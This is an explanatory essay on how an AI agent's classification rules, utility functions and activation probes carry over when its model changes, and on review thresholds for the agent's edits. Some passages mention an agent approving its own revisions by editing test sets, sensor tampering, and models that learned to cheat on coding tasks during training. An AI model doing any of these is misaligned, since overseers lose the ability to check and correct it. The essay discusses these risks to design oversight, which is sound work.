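*M* is the set of test incidents that the rule would treat differently after the edit. If *M* is not empty, the edit goes to the person responsible for the rule. This check catches the shortened definition of an access fault if the test incidents include one like the payroll folder incident. In principle, it does not flag the corrected typing error.

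But labels also change by chance. If each of 100 data exposures has a 6 percent chance of getting a different label when nothing has changed, the chance that all 100 keep their labels is about 0.2 percent. Almost every harmless edit would need review. Classifying each exposure several times reduces the noise, but the company will probably still have to tolerate a few changes.

That tolerance creates a loophole. Suppose the company doesn't review edits that move two or fewer of the 100 exposures. Twenty edits that each move one would take 20 exposures out of the rule without triggering a review. The company can prevent this by comparing each new scheme with the last edition a person approved, rather than with the previous version. The third exposure to leave the rule would then trigger a review, whichever edit moved it.

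The test can also miss kinds of incident that the set doesn't include, so the company should have a person audit some of the edits that passed automatically. If one in ten of these edits changes what a rule covers, auditing 20 at random gives about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

For the incident desk, the division of authority could look like this:

| Proposed change | Who decides |
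|---|---|
| An edit that moves no more test incidents across a rule's boundary than chance would | The agent, with a record of the edit and occasional audits |
| An edit that moves more than that | The person responsible for the rule, who reads the affected incidents |
| A category for a new kind of incident | The agent, but only as a provisional category that a human sees in full |
| A change to a rule, a metric's definition, the test incidents or the tolerance | A person with no stake in the resulting numbers |

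The last row matters most, because an agent that can edit the test incidents or the tolerance can approve its own revisions. The agent may suggest changes to either, but it shouldn't have permission to make them.

If 8 of the agent's 100 monthly edits need review and each affects five incidents, the person responsible has 40 incidents to read. At five minutes each, that takes a little over three hours instead of 33 hours. Auditing 20 of the other edits at 20 minutes each adds nearly seven hours, for a total of about ten hours. Auditing fewer edits would save time, but the audit is the company's main chance to find anything the automatic test missed.

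## When the new scheme has no counterpart for an old category

Correspondence tables, bridge coding and retention checks all require someone to classify the same case under both the old and the new scheme. The open payroll folder is a data exposure under one scheme and a permission error under the other, but it is an incident under both. Suppose the incident desk's agent stops recording incidents and instead estimates, for each pair of account and file, the chance that the account will open the file without a good reason. This may predict leaks much better, but leaving the payroll folder open to 400 employees for a week now slightly raises several hundred estimates, none of which corresponds to the folder incident. Nobody can count how many old data exposures went into each new category, because the new scheme doesn't sort incidents.

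A person could still apply the rule's written criteria to the folder if someone described what happened. If the agent no longer produces such descriptions, the company has to use the new estimates to work out where the old category applies. AI theorists have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the agent's own goal refers to things missing from its new model of the world.

### De Blanc's ontological crisis

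De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agent's utility function gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. The programmers wrote that function for the states in the agent's original model, so if the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function no longer applies to anything.

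For example, programmers might define temperature by the movement of atoms and tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

One option is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on its sensors may tamper with them.

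De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. It works for models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. For the old model, let *T*₀(*x*) be the table of probabilities that action *x* moves the world from one state to another, and let *A*₀ be the table of probabilities that each state produces each observation. *T*₁(*x*) and *A*₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model.

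The translation is a stochastic map *φ*, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If *φ*ᵢⱼ is the probability that new state *j* corresponds to old state *i*, the translated goal *U*∘*φ* gives new state *j* the value

Σᵢ *φ*ᵢⱼ *U*(*i*).

A new state is therefore worth half as much as a good old state if it corresponds to that state with probability 0.5 and to a worthless one otherwise.

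To find *φ*, de Blanc also looks for a map *ψ* in the other direction, and chooses the pair that minimizes

Σₓ *D*(*T*₁(*x*) ‖ *ψT*₀(*x*)*φ*) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀*φ*) + Σₓ *D*(*T*₀(*x*) ‖ *φT*₁(*x*)*ψ*) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁*ψ*).

The first term tests whether the old model can stand in for the new one. It translates a new state into old states, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the prediction back. It then compares the result with the new model's own prediction. The second term makes the same comparison for observations, and the last two test whether the new model can stand in for the old one. (The printed formula has an extra matrix in the second and fourth terms, which makes their dimensions inconsistent. This version follows de Blanc's explanation.)

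*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the columns of the two tables. It is zero if the columns are identical. If an outcome has probability 1 under *p* and 1/2 under *q*, the divergence is log 2.

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

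A computer program searched for the best maps by starting from random values and making small improvements. This is the best *φ* from ten runs:

| Old place | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old ends correspond to the new ends, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to the two old places between the ends. The old goal gave place 4 a value of 1 and the others 0. The translated goal does the same for new place 5, so the agent still goes to the right end. If its goal had been to stand in old place 3, new place 4 would be worth 1 and the middle place about 0.5.

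In the old corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place. In the new corridor they are different, and the method chooses the right end. De Blanc finds that choice more natural, and most people would probably agree. But if the programmer had chosen the place because it had a charging socket three steps from the left end, the agent would now stand away from the socket. Neither model records why the programmer wanted the agent there.

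### A bridge table without double-coded cases

The map *φ* has the same form as a bridge-coding table with each count divided by the total for its new category. Each column shows what share of a new category's cases came from each old category. If *U* is 1 for data exposures and 0 for everything else, *U*∘*φ* gives the share of each new category's cases that were data exposures under the old scheme. In the incident desk's bridge study, these shares were 0.70, 0.08 and 0.01, and the company used them to decide which categories to report. De Blanc's reverse map *ψ* has the same form as the transition coefficients that demographers use to convert old death counts.

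The numbers come from different evidence, however. A bridge study gets 0.70 by counting incidents that have both labels. De Blanc's program calculates 0.503 from the structure of the two models, without any cases classified under both, so that number doesn't mean the agent was in old place 2 about half the time it was in the middle.

This makes the method usable when double coding is impossible, but it also removes the main way of checking the result. If a model gives salary data and product data the same kinds of access and the same observations, exchanging the two would leave the divergence unchanged, so the method couldn't be used to tell which old category is which. A rule that protects salary data might then protect product data instead. One labeled example of each would be enough to distinguish them.

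The search can also stop at a bad map. De Blanc's program found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves even though a better one exists. A person can see which map makes sense for a corridor, but for a large model they would have only the divergence to go by.

Even the best result loses some information. De Blanc describes translating in one direction and back as close to recovering the original state. That is fair for the old places, since places 2 and 3 each return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but generous for the new middle place, where the probability is only 0.28.

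The corridor needs 20 numbers for each map. Two models with 1,000 states each would need a million per map, and a realistic model of a company's files would have far more than 1,000 states. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same, so it doesn't cover an agent that gains access to a new log.

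### An agent that never gives up its old categories

Another objection is that an agent need not have such a crisis. If programmers write its goal and all its possible theories in the same terms, the agent will explain any new evidence in those terms, and its goal will always apply.

A thought experiment about diamonds shows why this doesn't solve the problem. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent with vast computing power that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The companion article *Ontology identification* describes programmers who know about atoms but not nuclear physics. They build an agent that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms and tell it to count the carbon atoms with the right bonds.

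The real universe doesn't fit any theory that this agent can consider. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Its goal and categories haven't changed, but it no longer has any reason to make diamonds in the real universe.

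Most people would want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and to keep making diamonds. The article calls this step utility rebinding and states that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's *U*∘*φ* is arguably a candidate, though only for very small models.

Even a good formula would have to settle cases that didn't arise under the old definition. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond depends on why someone wanted diamonds.

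An agent could sensibly ask its programmers about such cases, but it has to recognize who they are. If it defines them as certain arrangements of classical atoms, it may not find any. An incident desk could have a small version of this problem if its agent sends doubtful cases to "the data protection lead" and then reorganizes its list of roles. The company should keep the name of the person who gets those questions somewhere the agent can't edit.

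Another possible solution is to describe what the category should look like in any reasonable model and search for it again each time the model changes. For carbon, the agent might look for things that are made of six each of three kinds of particle and bond to four similar things. This resembles a rule that states its own criteria. It works only if people understand the new model well enough to search it, and *Ontology identification* doesn't assume that they will.

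Examples might fill some of the gap, but *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where the missing information about human values would come from if a system learned the right translation from a narrow set of answers. One reply in the discussion is that this information comes from assuming a true boundary exists. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary carbon but less convincing for carbon-14, or for the payroll file in the outside AI service, where people may not have decided what they want.

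According to the article, these problems are likely to arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds first. An incident desk that replaces incidents with access estimates has similarly changed how it represents events, even though the company's files are the same.

### Several translations that fit every old case

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term model splintering for what happens when a better model makes an old concept ambiguous. Suppose the new model distinguishes everything the old one did and adds more detail. A map *q* then takes each new situation back to an old one by leaving out the extra detail. If *R* is the old reward, a new reward *R*\* agrees with it when

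*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*))

for every situation *e* that has an old counterpart. This is de Blanc's translation with every probability equal to 0 or 1.

The equation doesn't determine *R*\* in situations that have no old counterpart. Suppose that only people saw protected data in past incidents. A rule covering data that an unauthorized person could see would then give the same results for those incidents as a rule covering data that an unauthorized person or system could see. But the two rules give different results for the file in the AI service. If both are natural extensions of the old rule, the old rule has splintered.

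Armstrong suggests that an agent could detect this and then act cautiously or ask for help. The incident desk's provisional category does roughly that.

It is hard to define which extensions of a concept are "natural". Some strange rules will always agree with every past case, such as one that covers all data exposures except those on a printer the company hasn't bought yet. If every such rule counted, every concept would splinter constantly and the agent would never stop asking questions. Someone has to decide which extensions are simple enough to take seriously, and reasonable people may disagree.

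A concept can also become ambiguous even if the model doesn't change, as "data exposure" did when an employee used the AI service. Freezing the scheme therefore prevents only some of these cases.

### Kuhn's overlapping taxonomies

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, argued in his later work that some old categories can't be translated. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets include the sun and the moon but not the earth, while in Copernicus's they include the earth but not the sun or the moon. The two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Kuhn thought one language couldn't include both as kinds of thing, because they would lead to conflicting expectations about the objects they share, such as what those objects orbit.

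A translator without a matching category can list the old category's members instead. Ptolemy's planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. A rule about all seven can name them, even though it fails the exactness condition for whole Copernican categories. But the list doesn't settle whether the rule should cover later discoveries, such as the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo found in 1610.

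Kuhn himself answered that a person can learn both systems and move between them without translating one into the other. A historian, for example, can read Ptolemy correctly without replacing his terms with modern ones. A company does something similar when it keeps its March classifier running alongside the agent's new scheme. This works only as long as someone still describes what happened.

### When a concept is certain to carry over

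Some concepts survive even a drastic change of theory. Physicists no longer think of gases as made of small hard balls, but they still measure temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, something in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever he uses. When an agent changes its own model, Alice represents the old model and Bob the new one.

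Alice has this guarantee if Λ meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which requires that the observations be independent once Λ is known:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which requires that each observation alone be enough to determine Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is an approximate example. In a container of gas at a uniform temperature, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the same temperature, so redundancy holds. Given that temperature, the detailed motions in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other, so mediation holds too.

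Bob's variable must also meet the mediation condition, but it needn't be redundant. Given its value, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Alice's Λ therefore has one value for each value of Bob's variable, which makes Λ a function of that variable.

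No weaker condition would be enough, because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his variable. *X*₁ satisfies mediation, since nothing about it remains uncertain once it is known. Alice's Λ would then have to be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so Λ must be a function of *X*₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, and notes each time whether heads or tails came up more often. The two answers nearly always match unless the coin is almost fair. With every bias equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves an uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the other batch's answer. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first answer to within about 0.12 bits. (A fair coin flip has an uncertainty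 of 1 bit.)

For a yes-or-no category, an uncertainty of 0.12 bits allows an error rate of up to 6 percent. That is small for a scientific concept, but among 1,000 incidents it could mean 60 wrong answers. If only 100 of the incidents are data exposures, a rule could miss more than half of them.

Some data exposures leave the kind of evidence the theorem requires. If a criminal copies a customer list and offers it for sale, the server log and the advertisement each reveal the exposure. If a payroll folder was left accessible for a week but nobody opened it, the only evidence may be the permission record. The rule covers data that someone "could have seen", and a possibility often leaves one trace or none. This part of the rule is probably not a natural latent, so the company has no guarantee that a better model will contain it.

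### Agreement when the new model predicts better

The theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the two observations. An agent usually changes its model because the new one predicts some things more accurately, so the old and new models must differ in some of their predictions.

In de Blanc's corridor, the old and new models disagree about the observations that led to the change of model. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, the old model predicts that it will see the right end, and the new one predicts that it won't. The theorem therefore can't show from those observations that "the right end" carries over.

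The assumption requires the models to agree only about the chosen observations, so it is less restrictive than it may seem. Quantum physics corrected many classical predictions but left those for ordinary thermometer readings almost unchanged. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal of a certain room temperature, even though its new model no longer contains the atoms in the original definition.

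Small disagreements between the models' predictions are probably manageable too. The theorem's error terms don't cover them, only imperfect mediation and redundancy. But Wentworth and Lorell also prove a lemma that if a probability distribution has a certain structure, a nearby distribution has approximately the same structure. That should make it possible to extend the theorem to models that nearly agree.

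Before relying on a translation, a company can test whether the old and new models agree on the records that matter to its rule. It could choose two, such as the permission log and the log of outgoing files, and compare how well each model predicts them together. If the new model is better only at predicting something else, such as how long repairs take, the old category may carry over. If it is better at predicting who will open protected files, the company should expect to redefine the category.

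Agreement doesn't show where the concept is in the new model, either. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. *Condensation and relevance* explains that Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from a similar assumption, that agents agree about some given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The theory is meant to show that, under further conditions, these agents will share abstract concepts too.

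### Detectors that outlive the model they were trained on

Researchers can test whether concepts survive a change of language model by training a probe on one version and trying it on the next. A probe reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested probes on updated versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan measured AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did little harm, but fine-tuning did much more. After fine-tuning, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54 percent of the probe tests, depending on the method, and 13.75 percent ended below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

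The concept mattered as much as the update. These figures combine all the updates, including quantization:

| What the probe detects | Lost at least 0.05 | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic examples) | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests among similar safe ones | 7.9% | 0% |

Personal information is the concept closest to the incident desk's rule, and its probes were the most fragile. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handle personal information.

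In most cases, the information was still in the model. Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, and the median new probe recovered 98 percent of the lost performance. The old probes could also work again without new labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models and fitted a map *M* from the new activations to the old ones. If *h* is the old probe and *a* is a new activation, the repaired probe computes

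*h*(*M*(*a*)).

This has the same form as de Blanc's *U*∘*φ*, with a probe in place of the goal. But Duan fits the map to pairs of activations from the same texts, as in bridge coding, while de Blanc infers it from the structure of the two models. When Duan shuffled the pairs, the repair failed.

The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half its loss or rose above 0.70, so a repaired probe wasn't necessarily fully restored. But for personal information, the best repaired probes had an AUC of about 0.86, the same as before the update. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that a similar map fully restored its failed probes in all nine cases. Rotating the activations alone recovered only about half of what had changed, so the map also had to stretch or compress them.

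A company that uses a probe to find protected data should therefore save the old model's activations on a varied set of texts before the supplier withdraws it. Otherwise it will have no pairs from which to fit the map.

### A stable score with more false alarms

Other researchers found that old probes worked well without repair. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then tested them on two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on another system's reasoning. Changes in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman, who found that probes trained on base models often work on chat versions.

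These results conflict with Duan's less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and safe ones that use similar words, and Duan used the same set for the most stable of the four concepts. Neither result provides much evidence about personal information.

In Tsatsos's successor models, the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A simple geometric model predicts that a probe at an angle *θ* to the new direction keeps cos *θ* of the separation between the two groups, or 87 percent at 30 degrees. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 percent, more than their angles predicted. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' output. Measuring the angle is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

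AUC is also a poor substitute for testing the rule. It measures how well the probe ranks cases, but a rule usually applies above a fixed threshold. On a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms for 29 to 42 percent in the base models and, at the same threshold, 38 to 68 percent in the reasoning models, even though AUC had barely changed. A company that sends every flagged request to a human could see its workload rise sharply after a similar update, so it needs to recheck the threshold on labeled cases after every update.

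### When the new model behaves differently

Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, but it can work for properties of the text. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes among six models from four families, using 600 unlabeled sentences to align each pair of models. For three kinds of text property, including harmful requests, the moved probes achieved 94 to 99.5 percent of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained on the new model.

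The moved probes did worse at predicting sycophancy, here meaning that a model changes its answer to agree with the user. AUC fell from 0.82 for probes trained on the new model to 0.62 for one kind of moved probe, and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. Part of the problem was that the two models gave in to users on different prompts. Even a moved probe that perfectly predicts when the old model would give in can be wrong about the new model. No map between activations can fix that, so the company has to observe the new model's behavior and label it again.

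Alpman and Altun also found that more flexible maps matched the 600 sentences better but moved the probes less accurately. Those maps distorted the directions the probes needed. De Blanc's method could have the same problem, since a map that minimizes total divergence may be worst at the one distinction a rule depends on.

Retraining a probe doesn't always help either. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. New probes for that kind of cheating still separated cheating code from honest code, but new probes for deception in general did much worse. A rule about "deception" may therefore have no reliable detector in the trained model, even if a narrower rule about cheating on code does.

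Developers can also try to keep a concept in place during training. The method in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* trains small classifiers for chosen concepts together with the model and penalizes the model when those concepts become hard to read. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, independent probes then detected up to 64 chosen words with an AUC of 0.95 or more, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. With 512 words, the first version failed because the classifiers could score well by always answering "absent". Giving rare words more weight fixed this but made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. Keeping particular words readable in such a small model is much easier than doing the same for a concept like "data that someone could have seen". Developers also have to know before training which concepts later rules will need.
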